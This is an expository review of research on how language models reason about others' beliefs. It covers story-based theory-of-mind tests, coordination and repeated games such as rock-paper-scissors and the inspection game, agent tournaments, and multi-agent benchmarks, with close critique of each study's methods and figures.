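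General advice to reason helped much less than telling the models what to reason about. With both kinds of specific help, the models answered nearly all the questions correctly, which also shows that the questions are answerable. But a person who understood Mary's situation wouldn't need a reminder to consider what she was aware of.

These improvements have the same weakness as the original scores, because a hint could work by making a model answer as if every character were ignorant, as o3-mini may have done at high effort on the ToMi stories. Stories in which Mary does know about the mould would show whether the reminder has this effect.

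### Missing capacity or unused competence

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026) gives two explanations for the gap. One is missing capacity, where a model lacks some of the reasoning needed to turn a belief it has recognised into a prediction. The other is unused competence, where the model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't consistently apply it. A better prompt may be enough to fix unused competence, but missing capacity calls for a better model.

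Their clearest example is Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. On the SimpleToM stories, it recognised the character's state of mind 99.4 percent of the time but predicted her behaviour correctly only 28.9 percent of the time. Its average over all three questions was 51.5 percent, which conceals both results. The researchers then gave it several kinds of help:

| Help for Llama-3.1-8B | Behaviour | Judgement |
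|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 26.2% |
| Reminder of its own answer | 63.2% | 34.0% |
| One answered example | 66.0% | 14.0% |
| Brief training on one answered example | 37.1% | 26.4% |
| Reminder and brief training | 69.7% | 33.7% |

The brief training adjusted a small set of added parameters before each question, and the researchers reset them afterwards. The training helped a little, but most of the improvement came from the reminder alone.

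Saxena and colleagues warn that recovery with help does not prove that a model already had all the knowledge it needed. The improvement seems to favour unused competence, because the reminder more than doubled the behaviour score while containing no new facts about the story, only a question and the model's own answer. But the reminder also indicated that Mary's awareness matters. Similarly, a pupil might be unable to solve a geometry problem until the teacher says, "Use Pythagoras." The pupil knew the theorem, but knowing when to use it is part of knowing geometry, and the teacher supplied that part.

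An answered example may have taught Llama to choose the option in which nobody reacts to the problem, without thinking about what anyone knew. Each example was a behaviour question from the same type of situation, and its right answer was always what an unaware person would do. Llama's judgement score supports this explanation. If the example had brought out a general ability to apply beliefs, judgement should have improved along with behaviour, but it fell from 26.2 to 14.0 percent. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B showed the same pattern, with behaviour rising from 50.7 to 60.5 percent and judgement falling from 74.0 to 45.4 percent.

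The third model, OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B, answered every question about the character's state of mind correctly but only 3.1 percent of the judgement questions. A model that always answered "not aware" and "not reasonable" would get 100 percent on the first kind of question and zero on the second. Giving GPT-oss-20B an answered example from the same type of situation raised its judgement score to 26.8 percent, and an example from a different type raised it to 42.2 percent, which is still worse than guessing.

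The scoring method may have contributed to these low figures. Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the listed answers, so the model could not write out its reasoning first, as GPT-oss normally does. Gu and colleagues, who had Llama-3.1-8B choose a letter, reported 88.1 percent for awareness, 38.5 for behaviour and 54.6 for judgement. Both teams found a large gap between awareness and behaviour, but their judgement scores for the same model differ by 28 points, so the exact size of any one gap should be given little weight.

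Failure despite help doesn't prove that a model lacks the capacity either, since another kind of help might have worked. Still, one result suggests that models sometimes need more than a reminder. In a test called DynToM, characters' beliefs, emotions and intentions change over five scenes, and some questions ask how they changed. Supplying a table of the correct mental states raised Llama's overall score only from 19.7 to 22.0 percent and Qwen's from 35.7 to 42.2 percent. Chance is about 14 percent. These models had trouble reasoning about the mental states even when they no longer had to identify them.

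The gap doesn't always appear. On DynToM, Qwen did better on the applied questions than on the explicit ones, and on another test, OpenToM, the differences were small. All three models are small by current standards, with roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters. The gap also appeared in GPT-5, a much more capable model, but Gu and colleagues did not try their reminders on it.

### The same decision in two worlds

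SimpleToM keeps the story and changes the question. In February 2026, Muchovej and colleagues published tests that also change the setting. The researchers treat each of the three features they expect of a causal theory of mind as a separate requirement.

- Coherence: the system combines beliefs, desires and costs in a systematic way to predict actions.
- Abstractness: it applies the same principles in situations that look different.
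- Consistency: its predictions of actions from mental states fit its inferences of mental states from actions.

The last two don't require the system to think like a human. Suppose a model predicts that people will seek out food they dislike. If it is shown someone choosing oranges, it should infer that the person dislikes oranges. That inference would be wrong about people but consistent with the model's prediction, and Muchovej and colleagues would count the consistency in the model's favour.

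In the first setting, Jason is in a room, standing next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. He can't see inside, but he has beliefs about the contents, and he likes at least one of the two fruits. The task is to predict which container he will open. There are nine combinations of beliefs about the two containers, three of likes and dislikes, and nine of actual contents, for a total of 243 cases. The actual contents should not affect the prediction, because Jason doesn't know them.

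The second setting is a foreign film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours. Each film is action, romance or a mixture of the two, and the character, who barely speaks the local language, has beliefs about which kind each one is. The earlier film replaces the box, the later film replaces the basket, and the wait replaces the walk, so each of the 243 cases in the room has a counterpart at the festival.

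Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of HumanToM, a simple program that follows rules for rational choice. In the container cases, the program predicts that Jason will cross the room only if he thinks the box contains nothing he likes and the basket contains something he likes. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that GPT-4o agreed with the program in 87.24 percent of the container cases and 60.08 percent of the film cases.

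The first figure is only slightly higher than a model would get by always answering "box", because the program chooses the box in about 85 percent of cases. The program chooses the basket in the other 36 of the 243 cases. The published percentages show that GPT-4o chose the basket in 34 of those 36 cases and in 29 of the remaining 207. At the festival, it chose the later film in all 36 cases where the program did, but also in 97 of the other 207.

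GPT-4o nearly always sent the character to the later film when it was worth the wait. Its main mistake was to do so when the earlier film would have been good enough. This looks more like trouble weighing the character's beliefs and desires against the wait than a failure to consider them.

Some of those 97 choices may also be sensible, because the two worlds don't match exactly. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed box, but someone who dislikes romance can't watch only the action half of a mixed film, and might well wait for a pure action film. Someone who likes both genres might prefer a film that combines them. These possibilities cover 36 cases, so they can explain at most about a third of the disagreements.

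The wording may explain some of the rest. In *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a short early report of the research, models had to say which container John "would" take fruit from but which screening Alex "should" go to. "Should" can be a request for advice, and good advice would depend on which films are actually showing, not on what Alex believes.

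### Comparing a model with itself

To test abstractness without assuming that HumanToM is right, the researchers checked whether GPT-4o's own answers in one world predicted its answers in the other. They correlated the probabilities it gave to each answer in the two worlds, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would be no relationship.

For predictions of actions, the correlation was 0.48. The researchers also reversed the task, telling GPT-4o what the character did and asking what he believed, what he liked, or both. The correlation was 0.78 for beliefs, 0.18 for desires and 0.39 for both. They conclude that GPT-4o has no abstract theory of mind, though its inferences about beliefs may come closer to one.

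The result for beliefs could have a simpler explanation. GPT-4o still had information about what was really in the containers or showing at the festival when it inferred the character's beliefs. If it tended to assume that the character was right, its answers would match across the two worlds without much reasoning about his action. The low correlation for desires is also ambiguous, because an action often reveals little about what someone wants. If Jason opens a nearby box that he thinks holds only apples, we learn almost nothing about whether he likes oranges. A model has to guess, and its guesses may differ between fruit and films.

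A third study tested consistency within each world. The stricter version used Bayes' rule to calculate what GPT-4o should infer from an action, given the model's own predictions, and compared this with what it actually inferred. In the container world, the calculated and actual inferences were not positively correlated. In the film world, Muchovej and colleagues report correlations of 0.57 for desires, 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 for both together.

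The more lenient version gave GPT-4o's inference back to it as a premise. For example, if GPT-4o had inferred from Jason's walk to the basket that he disliked apples, it then had to predict that he would walk to the basket given that dislike. Any explanation that led GPT-4o to predict the observed action counted as a success.

| What GPT-4o inferred | Containers | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 77.55% | 81.13% |
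| Desires | 57.6% | 83.45% |
| Both together | 55.56% | 88.89% |

Muchovej and colleagues expected scores near 100 percent and concluded that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated. This conclusion fits some of the container results but is too strong for the film results. The task of inferring both together had only 18 questions in each world, and GPT-4o succeeded on 10 with containers and 16 with films. Random inferences would succeed on about nine. GPT-4o's film answers were therefore far from random, although they didn't fit Bayes' rule well.

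GPT-4o agreed with the human-like program more often in the container world than in the film world, but on the lenient test its answers were more consistent in the film world. A test that only compared its predictions with human-like ones would not have shown this difference.

### Later models and people

All these results come from one model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which Muchovej and colleagues tested in November 2024 because they considered it the most advanced model widely available. They expect other language models to have similar problems but have no results to show this. Their method needs access to the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, which ruled out Claude 3.5. Researchers could instead estimate these probabilities by asking a model the same question many times and counting its answers.

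Evidence from another task suggests that GPT-4o's results may not predict those of its successors. In a study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely someone was to look for an object in each of several coloured containers, where the correct answer was the blue one. GPT-4o gave the blue container a probability of only 43 percent when the prompt did not reveal the object's real location, but about 77 percent when it did. GPT-5 was nearly perfect in both cases. At least one kind of inconsistency therefore largely disappeared, but this doesn't show that GPT-5 would be consistent across containers and films, especially since it still had a large gap on SimpleToM.

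People were not perfectly consistent on the coloured containers either. In an earlier experiment with the same task, adults gave different estimates depending on whether they knew where the object really was. Psychologists call this bias the curse of knowledge, and GPT-5 did not show it.

These studies don't show how consistent people would be about Jason and the film festival, because HumanToM is a program and Muchovej and colleagues report no human answers. People might reasonably treat walking and waiting differently, since most would walk 50 steps for a fruit they like but fewer would wait an extra 85 minutes for a film. They might also lose concentration over hundreds of nearly identical questions. A fair comparison would require giving people a sample of the same cases in both worlds and measuring how well their answers in one predict their answers in the other. GPT-4o's 0.48 would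 be a clear failure if people scored 0.9, but much weaker evidence that the model lacks something if they scored 0.6.

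## Games against unfamiliar partners

GPT-4o's predictions about fruit were a poor guide to its predictions about films. A more practical inconsistency can appear when a model has to act. It may correctly predict what someone else will do but not use that prediction to choose its own move. Tests built from stories can't reveal this because the model doesn't make any moves in them.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call most theory of mind benchmarks for language models "broken" because they don't test whether a model can adapt to a new partner. When testing people, it is usually enough to ask for predictions, because people tend to act on them. Someone who expects rain, for example, will probably take an umbrella. Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume language models will act consistently with their predictions.

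They therefore separate two abilities. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what others will do, or to report what they think. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own actions to them. In a game, the literal score is the share of the partner's moves that a model predicts correctly. The functional score is the model's regret, meaning the points it loses by not playing the best strategy against that particular partner:

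regret = sum over all rounds of (r* − r)

Here r is what the model earned in a round and r* is what the best strategy would have earned. Riemer and colleagues also calculate the regret of an imaginary player who always makes the best reply to the model's predictions. If that player does well and the model does badly, the model had the information it needed and didn't use it.

### A partner who always plays rock

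The simplest test is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner who makes the same move every time. A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, playing paper every round earns the maximum of 100 points. A player might reasonably need a few rounds to discover this.

A player who chooses at random wins, draws and loses about equally often and scores roughly zero, a regret of 1 point per round. Random play is the game's Nash equilibrium, so no opponent can exploit it, but it misses the chance to win every round against a partner who only plays rock. Several open models nevertheless played almost exactly at random. The figures below are averages over partners who always played rock, always paper or always scissors.

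| Player | Partner's moves predicted | Points lost per round | Points lost per round by following its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

At these rates, Llama 2 would predict "rock" correctly in about 97 of the 100 rounds. If it had played the winning move against each prediction, it would have scored about 95 of the 100 available points, but it actually scored 3.

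The high prediction scores may not show much understanding of the partner, though. After a long run of rocks, the most likely next word is "rock", and language models first learn to continue sequences. Riemer and colleagues point out that the Llama 2 versions with further training as chat assistants predicted slightly worse but played slightly better. So the gap between prediction and play may reflect the difference between continuing a text and making a decision, and the models may understand little about the partner in either case.

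Llama 3 70B lost 0.444 points per round when the researchers simply asked it for a move, and 0.213 when it reasoned step by step. When they told it the partner's actual next move, it still lost 0.238, although it only had to name the move that beats, for example, rock. Adding an instruction to maximise its reward reduced the loss to 0.153, and also removing the payoff table from the prompt reduced it to 0.103. Since the model played better with a shorter prompt, it was probably having trouble with the long one, so at least part of its failure had little to do with understanding other players.

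By contrast, the distilled version of R1, a smaller reasoning model, played slightly better than the learning program but predicted fewer than two-thirds of its partner's moves. It may simply have noticed that one move kept winning. It did much worse against tit-for-tat partners, who respond to the other player's previous move. In rock-paper-scissors it lost 0.906 points per round to such a partner, while the program lost 0.224. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate or betray the other, its loss rose from 0.121 with unchanging partners to 4.789 with tit-for-tat ones. But it did better than the program with both kinds of partner in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to meet but prefer different places.

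A player doesn't need to work out the beliefs of a partner who always plays rock, and the learning program succeeds without representing any. Riemer and colleagues accept this, and deliberately define functional theory of mind to cover any player that adapts well, however it does so, because they think only the result matters in practice. On the stricter definition used by most psychologists, beating such a partner is not evidence of theory of mind, though failing to beat it is still informative, because a player that can't exploit a partner who plays rock a hundred times in a row is unlikely to exploit a subtler pattern.

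They also concede that literal theory of mind may be enough for a system that only advises people, and that a little training would fix the rock-paper-scissors problem. But they argue that companies seldom retrain a model for each user, so it has to adapt from the conversation alone. Some models still fail to adapt this way. In *SAGE* (2026), a language model given a plain prompt fell well behind in a card game against an opponent who followed a fixed rule for matching cards to prizes. A system designed to identify the opponent's type from its behaviour made steady gains against the same rule.

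### Choosing the same word

A repeated game gives the player many chances to learn from results. The Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task has one move and no feedback, so each player has to reason from what it knows about the other's knowledge. *Beyond Sally-Anne*, by Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, introduced the task in July 2026. It is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied focal points, which are options that two players can each expect the other to choose without communicating.

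Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words in random order. They win only if they pick the same word. In one scenario, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The expected answer depends on what each player knows.

| What the players know | Expected word | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches | It belongs to both trades |
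| The tailor knows that the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon can't aim for a tailor's word, so the tailor has to choose the surgeon's |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle | Neither can expect a stranger to favour the words of their own trade |

The players also learn from the prompts about each other's knowledge. In the asymmetric condition, for example, the surgeon learns that the partner knows who he is. Without this information, he would have no reason to think "scalpel" was any better than "bicycle".

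Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models, from small open ones with a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model played 90 games, covering 10 scenarios in all three conditions with three prompts. One prompt asked only for a word, another told the model to think step by step, and the third told it to consider what the other player knew and would do.

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time in the symmetric and asymmetric conditions, whatever the prompt. When neither player knew the other's profession, it did poorly unless it was prompted to think about the other player. Most of the other models chose the expected word only about 20 to 30 percent of the time in the asymmetric condition. When neither player knew the other's profession, most chose it 10 to 30 percent of the time with the most helpful prompt and almost never with the others.

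Two players choosing at random would both choose the expected word in one game out of 16, or about 6 percent of the time, so most models did better than chance in the asymmetric condition. But the surgeon's role is easy, because a surgeon who thinks only of himself will correctly choose "scalpel." The tailor has to consider the surgeon, and most failures came from the player in the tailor's position, who chose either its own word or the shared one.

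In many of the failed games, the models correctly described both players' knowledge in their written reasoning but then made a choice that didn't follow from it. Riemer and colleagues found a similar gap, but these games had no long record of past rounds that could have confused the models.

### How far to trust the word game

The researchers decided in advance which answers were right, and some of their decisions are debatable. If the tailor and the surgeon know each other's professions and both choose "scalpel", they win the game, but the researchers count this as accidental. The answer for two strangers is the hardest to defend. "Bicycle" stands out because it is unrelated to the other words, but "stitches" also stands out because it is related to two of them. "Stitches" would be an excellent choice if a perceptive tailor guessed from "scalpel" that the partner works in medicine and the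 surgeon guessed from "fabric" that the partner works in tailoring.

This doesn't justify the models' failures, however. Nearly all the failures between strangers involved a player choosing the word related to its own profession. A tailor has no reason to expect a stranger to say "fabric", regardless of whether "bicycle" or "stitches" is the better choice.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, so the words it considers related helped to determine the right answers. Some of the links are less obvious than "stitches". A chef and a software engineer should meet at "server", and a marine biologist and a maths teacher at "school". A model that misses the pun will fail the symmetric condition even if it understands its partner. Two of the ten scenarios are also nearly identical, both about a tailor and a surgeon. Each model played only ten games for each combination of condition and prompt,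 so a score of 30 percent for one combination means three games.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the models' reasoning, guided by ten examples the researchers had marked themselves. The researchers have not yet measured how well its judgements agree with people's. This affects their explanations of why models failed, but not the success rates, because anyone can check whether two words match.

The more important limitation is that every model played only with a copy of itself. Two copies may agree because they make the same associations, including odd ones that nobody else would share. Being alike wasn't enough, since the weaker models also played with copies of themselves and usually failed. But Gemini's near-perfect scores might fall if its partner were a different model or a person. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) examines focal points among different models and warns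 that what stands out to a model may not stand out to people. Rocca and colleagues plan to test mixed pairs and human players, which could show how many human tailors would say "scalpel".

### Telling beliefs from habits

A player can do well in a repeated game by working out what the opponent expects or by repeating whatever has worked. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (August 2026), Sohail, Zhong and colleagues tried to distinguish these strategies by looking at each choice in sequence instead of only the final score. Their study covers 2,099 model runs and 251 people.

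In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Working is better for the employee if the employer inspects, and shirking is better otherwise. The people and models always played the employee, for 150 rounds. The employer was a program that tracked how often the employee worked and accounted for how its own past choices would affect what the employee expected.

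The researchers compared three accounts of how the employee might be choosing:

- Reward learning: the employee repeats choices that have paid well and pays no attention to the employer.
- Fictitious play: the employee estimates how often the employer inspects and makes the best reply. This requires a belief about the employer.
- Influence play: the employee also considers how the employer will react to the employee's own choices. This requires a belief about the employer's beliefs.

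These accounts often predict the same choice, but not always. Suppose the employee works and the employer doesn't inspect. An employee using fictitious play will think inspections are less likely and lean towards shirking. A reward learner will have learned only about working, because that is what it did. Now suppose the employee has got away with shirking several times. A reward learner and an employee using fictitious play will both keep shirking, but one using influence play may start to work, expecting the employer to have noticed.

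The researchers fit each account by finding the settings, such as how quickly beliefs change, that make the player's actual choices most probable. They then compare how well the accounts predict choices, with a penalty for flexibility, because a flexible account can fit almost anything. A fourth account, used as a baseline, describes a player who chooses each of the two options at a fixed rate and never learns. Finally, they use the best-scoring account to simulate the game and check whether the simulated play resembles the original player's.

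Some models also received a prompt to predict the employer's choice before making their own. GPT-5 did not, because it already reasons before answering. Payoffs in the table range from 0 to 1.

| Player | Average payoff | Rounds worked | Changed choice from last round | Best account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.545 | 34% | 46% | Influence play |
| GPT-5 | 0.533 | 34% | 53% | Influence play |
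| GPT-4.1 | 0.371 | 5% | 4% | Reward learning |
| GPT-4.1, told to predict | 0.556 | 47% | 70% | Influence play |
| DeepSeek | 0.359 | 1% | 0.4% | Reward learning |
| DeepSeek, told to predict | 0.502 | 40% | 39% | Fictitious play |

GPT-5's payoffs did not differ significantly from people's, and neither did GPT-4.1's when it was prompted to predict. Without that prompt, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek shirked nearly all the time, whatever the employer did.

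Reward learning described DeepSeek's choices poorly, though the other accounts were even worse. When the researchers simulated a reward learner fitted to those choices, it worked in 66 percent of rounds, while DeepSeek had worked in about 1 percent. Influence play described GPT-5 much better. The influence-play simulation reproduced how often GPT-5 worked and what it earned, but changed its choice less often than GPT-5 did.

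It is also unclear why asking for predictions helped. Sohail and colleagues attribute the benefit to better reasoning about the opponent, and GPT-4.1 did predict the employer's choices better than chance. But DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted significantly worse than chance, yet its payoff still rose by more than half, so accurate prediction is unlikely to explain its gain. The prompt may have helped mainly by breaking the models' habit of making the same choice every time, since the groups that changed their choices more often tended to earn more.

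### Opponents of different depths

The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs that reasoned to different depths. A level-0 player doesn't consider how the other player is thinking. A level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 player, and a level-2 player makes the best reply to a level-1 player. A player wins by reasoning exactly one level deeper than the opponent, because a player who goes too deep answers moves that the opponent never considers.

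Each program played 40 rounds. For the language models, the researchers replaced rock, paper and scissors with the letters J, Q and Z, because models tend to pick some of the usual names more often than others.

GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three programs. Its scores also rose as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people's fell slightly and DeepSeek's fell sharply. Sohail and colleagues used another model of how players make choices, called CHASE, to estimate how deeply each player thought the opponent was reasoning. By this measure, GPT-5 usually settled on reasoning one level deeper than the opponent, whatever the opponent's depth. People clearly did so only against the simplest program.

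These estimates need some caution. Using CHASE, the researchers found no dominant belief about the opponent's level in almost half of the rounds, and they left those rounds out of the analysis. Players who adapted to the right level more often did not earn significantly more. The best-fitting model also doesn't measure skill, because CHASE, which describes a player who adapts to the opponent's level, fit both people and DeepSeek best even though DeepSeek did much worse.

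The comparison also favoured the models. They could see the last ten rounds in the prompt, while people had to remember them and choose within three seconds. Each person played all three opponents in turn, but each model run faced only one, and the researchers combined separate runs into complete "participants" for the analysis of choices. With ten rounds of history and time to think, GPT-5 might have found a pattern in the program's moves without inferring what the program believed. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same record would have made the comparison stronger.

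A different study reached a similar conclusion about people and models. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), each language model played 20 games of 300 rounds against each of 15 rock-paper-scissors programs, making 90,000 choices in all. The researchers then used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for computer programs, to find short programs that behaved like the players. The programs for the strongest models kept more sophisticated records of the opponent than those for people. Because the search could invent its own accounts, the result depends less on a short list that the researchers had drawn up. (Google also makes Gemini, one of the models tested.)

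### What a tournament ranking measures

Opponents written by researchers are predictable by design. A tournament can supply more varied ones. *MINDGAMES* (2026), published in May 2026 and unrelated to a persuasion game of the same name, reports on a competition in which 76 teams entered 944 agents. They played four games:

- Colonel Blotto: two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields.
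- Iterated prisoner's dilemma: three players talk, then choose whether to cooperate with or betray each of the others.
- Codenames: one player gives a one-word clue to help a teammate pick the right words from a board.
- Secret Mafia: a hidden minority tries to eliminate the other players, who vote on whom to suspect.

Together these games cover hidden plans, trust, cooperation and lying. But an agent also has to make legal moves to win, and many could not do this reliably. In the final stage, at least one player made an error in 50.3 percent of the Secret Mafia games, 38.6 percent of the Codenames games and 8.5 percent of the Colonel Blotto games. The rate was zero for the prisoner's dilemma, partly because the software turned any invalid move into cooperation.

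Errors had a large effect on the Secret Mafia rankings. The top agent among the smaller models made an error in only 4 of its 130 games, but an opponent made one in 129, and 61 of its games ended because of an opponent's error. Games that ended this way lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game, so agents hardly had time to deceive each other. The organisers conclude that the ranking mostly shows which agents survived other agents' mistakes. They consider the prisoner's dilemma and Colonel Blotto rankings much easier to interpret.

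An 8-billion-parameter model that one team had trained on the games came first across Colonel Blotto, Codenames and the prisoner's dilemma, ahead of entries that used GPT-5 with prompts alone. The win doesn't necessarily mean that the model understood opponents better. Another team's trained agents overfitted to particular troop allocations in Colonel Blotto and fell into constant betrayal in the prisoner's dilemma. The organisers suspect that many trained agents learned to exploit the opponents they met in training and would do worse against new ones. Testing this would require held-out partners, whose strategies the agents had never encountered. The competition did not control for such prior exposure, although the organisers have since released a fixed set of opponents for testing new agents.

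### An audit that corrected itself

Errors can mislead researchers even more when the software hides them. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) re-examined their own study, first released in March 2026, which covered seven models and 1,855 games, including a bluffing game, a prisoner's dilemma and an auction.

The researchers had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, or word fragments. Reasoning models often used up this limit on hidden reasoning and returned no answer. The software then made a move for them without reporting a problem. In the bluffing game, this happened in 99.5 percent of turns for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 86 percent for GPT-5-mini. In the prisoner's dilemma, the software counted an empty answer as a betrayal. Kimi K2 gave empty answers in 78 percent of its turns in that game, but in the first release the researchers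 had credited it with "strategic defection timing".

The auction was even more misleading, because the software replaced missing answers with the theoretically ideal bid, so a model that gave no answers looked like an excellent bidder. Other models' ratings also changed once the researchers removed the invalid turns, because those models had been winning against opponents that weren't making valid moves.

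The standard for good bluffing was wrong too. Each player in that game receives a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one, and the opponent may challenge the claim. According to the first release, an ideal player with a low number (3 or less) would bluff 34 percent of the time, and models had converged on this rate. Pechon-Elkins and Chun then solved the game as the models had actually played it and found an ideal strategy that always bluffs with a 1 or 2 and never with anything higher. A player using it bluffs with two of the three low numbers (67 percent) and two of all six numbers (33 percent). The first release had confused these two rates. Turns with no answer had also pulled the models' average down towards 34 percent, because the software recorded each one as a claim of 1, which can never be a bluff. With those turns excluded, the bluffing rate for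 low numbers ranged from 48 to 64 percent over the course of the game.

The last major correction reversed a result about wording. The first release reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini stopped bluffing completely when the rules were written in drier language, because the analysis had found no data for those versions and recorded zero. With the data restored, Claude Haiku bluffed with about 59 percent of its low numbers under every wording. GPT-4o-mini bluffed with 8 percent under the original wording and 65 to 67 percent under the two drier ones.

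Pechon-Elkins and Chun also found that a fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted its later choices at least as well as any theory of strategic play they tried. Accounts of reasoning that are fitted to choices therefore need to be compared with fixed rates. Sohail and colleagues made this comparison in their inspection game and found that influence play predicted GPT-5's choices far better, which strengthens their conclusion about GPT-5.

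### Why the results disagree

Some language models in these studies fail to beat a partner who only plays rock, some outplay people at the same game, and some can't agree on a word with a copy of themselves. Much of the disagreement between these results comes from the age of the models. The worst rock-paper-scissors results came from Llama 2 and other models from 2023, while Sohail and colleagues tested the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Even in the study by Riemer and colleagues, the one reasoning model had no trouble with partners who never changed their move. Most of the models in the word game were newer than Llama 2 but small, and the only leading model did far better than the rest.

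Prompting can matter as much as a new generation of models. In the inspection game, GPT-4.1 performed far below people but matched them when the prompt told it to predict first. This instruction doesn't always work, however. It left DeepSeek's overall score at rock-paper-scissors unchanged, and asking Mixtral for a prediction first did not close the gap that Riemer and colleagues found. GPT-4o-mini's bluffing shows that the wording of the rules alone can make a model look timid or bold.

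The games also require different skills. A player facing an unchanging partner can learn from its winnings without considering anyone's beliefs. Against a level-2 opponent, it helps to work out what the opponent expects, but the player can also use feedback from each round to correct a mistaken idea. The tailor and the surgeon get no feedback and have to rely entirely on what each knows about the other. A single model could therefore succeed at rock-paper-scissors, as GPT-5 did, and still have difficulty with two strangers, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

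## Acting on others' beliefs in simulated worlds and with real people

The MINDGAMES organisers suspected that many trained agents had overfitted to familiar opponents. Game-playing agents had this problem before language models entered tournaments. An agent that practises only with copies of itself can become an excellent partner for those copies but a poor one for anyone else.

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, dealt with this by separating the world from the other players in it. Agents could train in a world for any length of time, but they didn't meet their test partners until the test. The researchers compare this to developing self-driving cars. A company can study the roads in advance, but it doesn't know how many of the other cars will be its own, a competitor's or driven by people.

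Melting Pot has 21 worlds, for between 2 and 16 players, and about 85 test scenarios. The tested agents outnumber the strangers in "resident" scenarios and are outnumbered in "visitor" scenarios, where they may have to notice the strangers' customs and follow them. In Clean Up, for example, players earn rewards by picking berries, which grow badly if nobody cleans the river. One of the strangers cleans only when others do.

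High scores in training often didn't carry over to games with strangers. Some agents had trained to maximise the whole group's reward instead of their own. In two of the worlds, two kinds of group-minded agent did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts, but with strangers they scored much closer to random play. They had only ever met cooperators and had no defence against anyone else. One of these worlds was based on the stag hunt, in which hunting together gives the highest reward, but only if everyone joins in. But in Clean Up, only group-minded agents learned to do significantly better than random.

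A low score in Melting Pot can have many causes. The agents saw their world as small images and had to discover its rules for themselves. None of them learned the cooking games, even with familiar partners. Comparing training and test scores largely controls for these problems, because only the partners change.

### The Concordia contest

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, applied the same idea to language models in a 2024 contest with 25 teams. Every team had to use the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and wrote only the code around it, which could manage the model's memory or do calculations for it.

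The agents described in words what they wanted to do, and a "game master" program decided what happened. There were five kinds of situation: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over prices, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants playing a series of small games. Teams could practise on public scenarios before the organisers ran the agents on 14 held-out ones. These had different times, places, numbers of players and partners, but the five underlying dilemmas stayed the same, so the structure was mostly familiar.

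The average score was 0.426, where 0 was the worst possible score and 1 the best. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they expected it to require. Labels for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered a scenario's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best agents differed from the rational agent mainly in their skill at persuasion.

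The average is hard to interpret without scores from people, who might not get near 1 either when some of their partners are designed to be stubborn. Several teams' reports that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios than on the held-out tests are more informative. Smith and colleagues suspect overfitting. They also acknowledge that Gemma sometimes failed to produce meaningful output, so the contest is poor evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

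Researchers can also change the game while keeping the same partner. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* (2026), models predicted human players' moves almost as accurately as people did, but unlike people, they didn't improve over the rounds. They also failed to apply what they had learned about a player to a different game.

### Household tasks with secrets

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) uses the same tasks to test both acting and reporting. Its 300 tasks take place in simulated 3D homes, nearly always with two or three agents. Each agent has private information, can't enter certain rooms and can send only a few messages. In just over half of the tasks, some agents can't contact each other directly. Half of the tasks are purely cooperative, and in the other half agents also have private goals.

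The goal of each task is a formula. A simple one might be:

on(bowl, table) ∧ open(cabinet) ∧ K₀(K₁(on(bowl, table)))

K₁ means "agent 1 knows that", so the last part requires agent 0 to know that agent 1 knows the bowl is on the table. The tasks use up to three nested levels of knowledge. To check that a goal is achievable, a program turns each piece of knowledge into an ordinary fact and adds steps in which an agent learns something by being in the right room or by receiving a message. Each message uses up part of the sender's allowance. A standard planning program then searches for a sequence of steps that reaches the goal.

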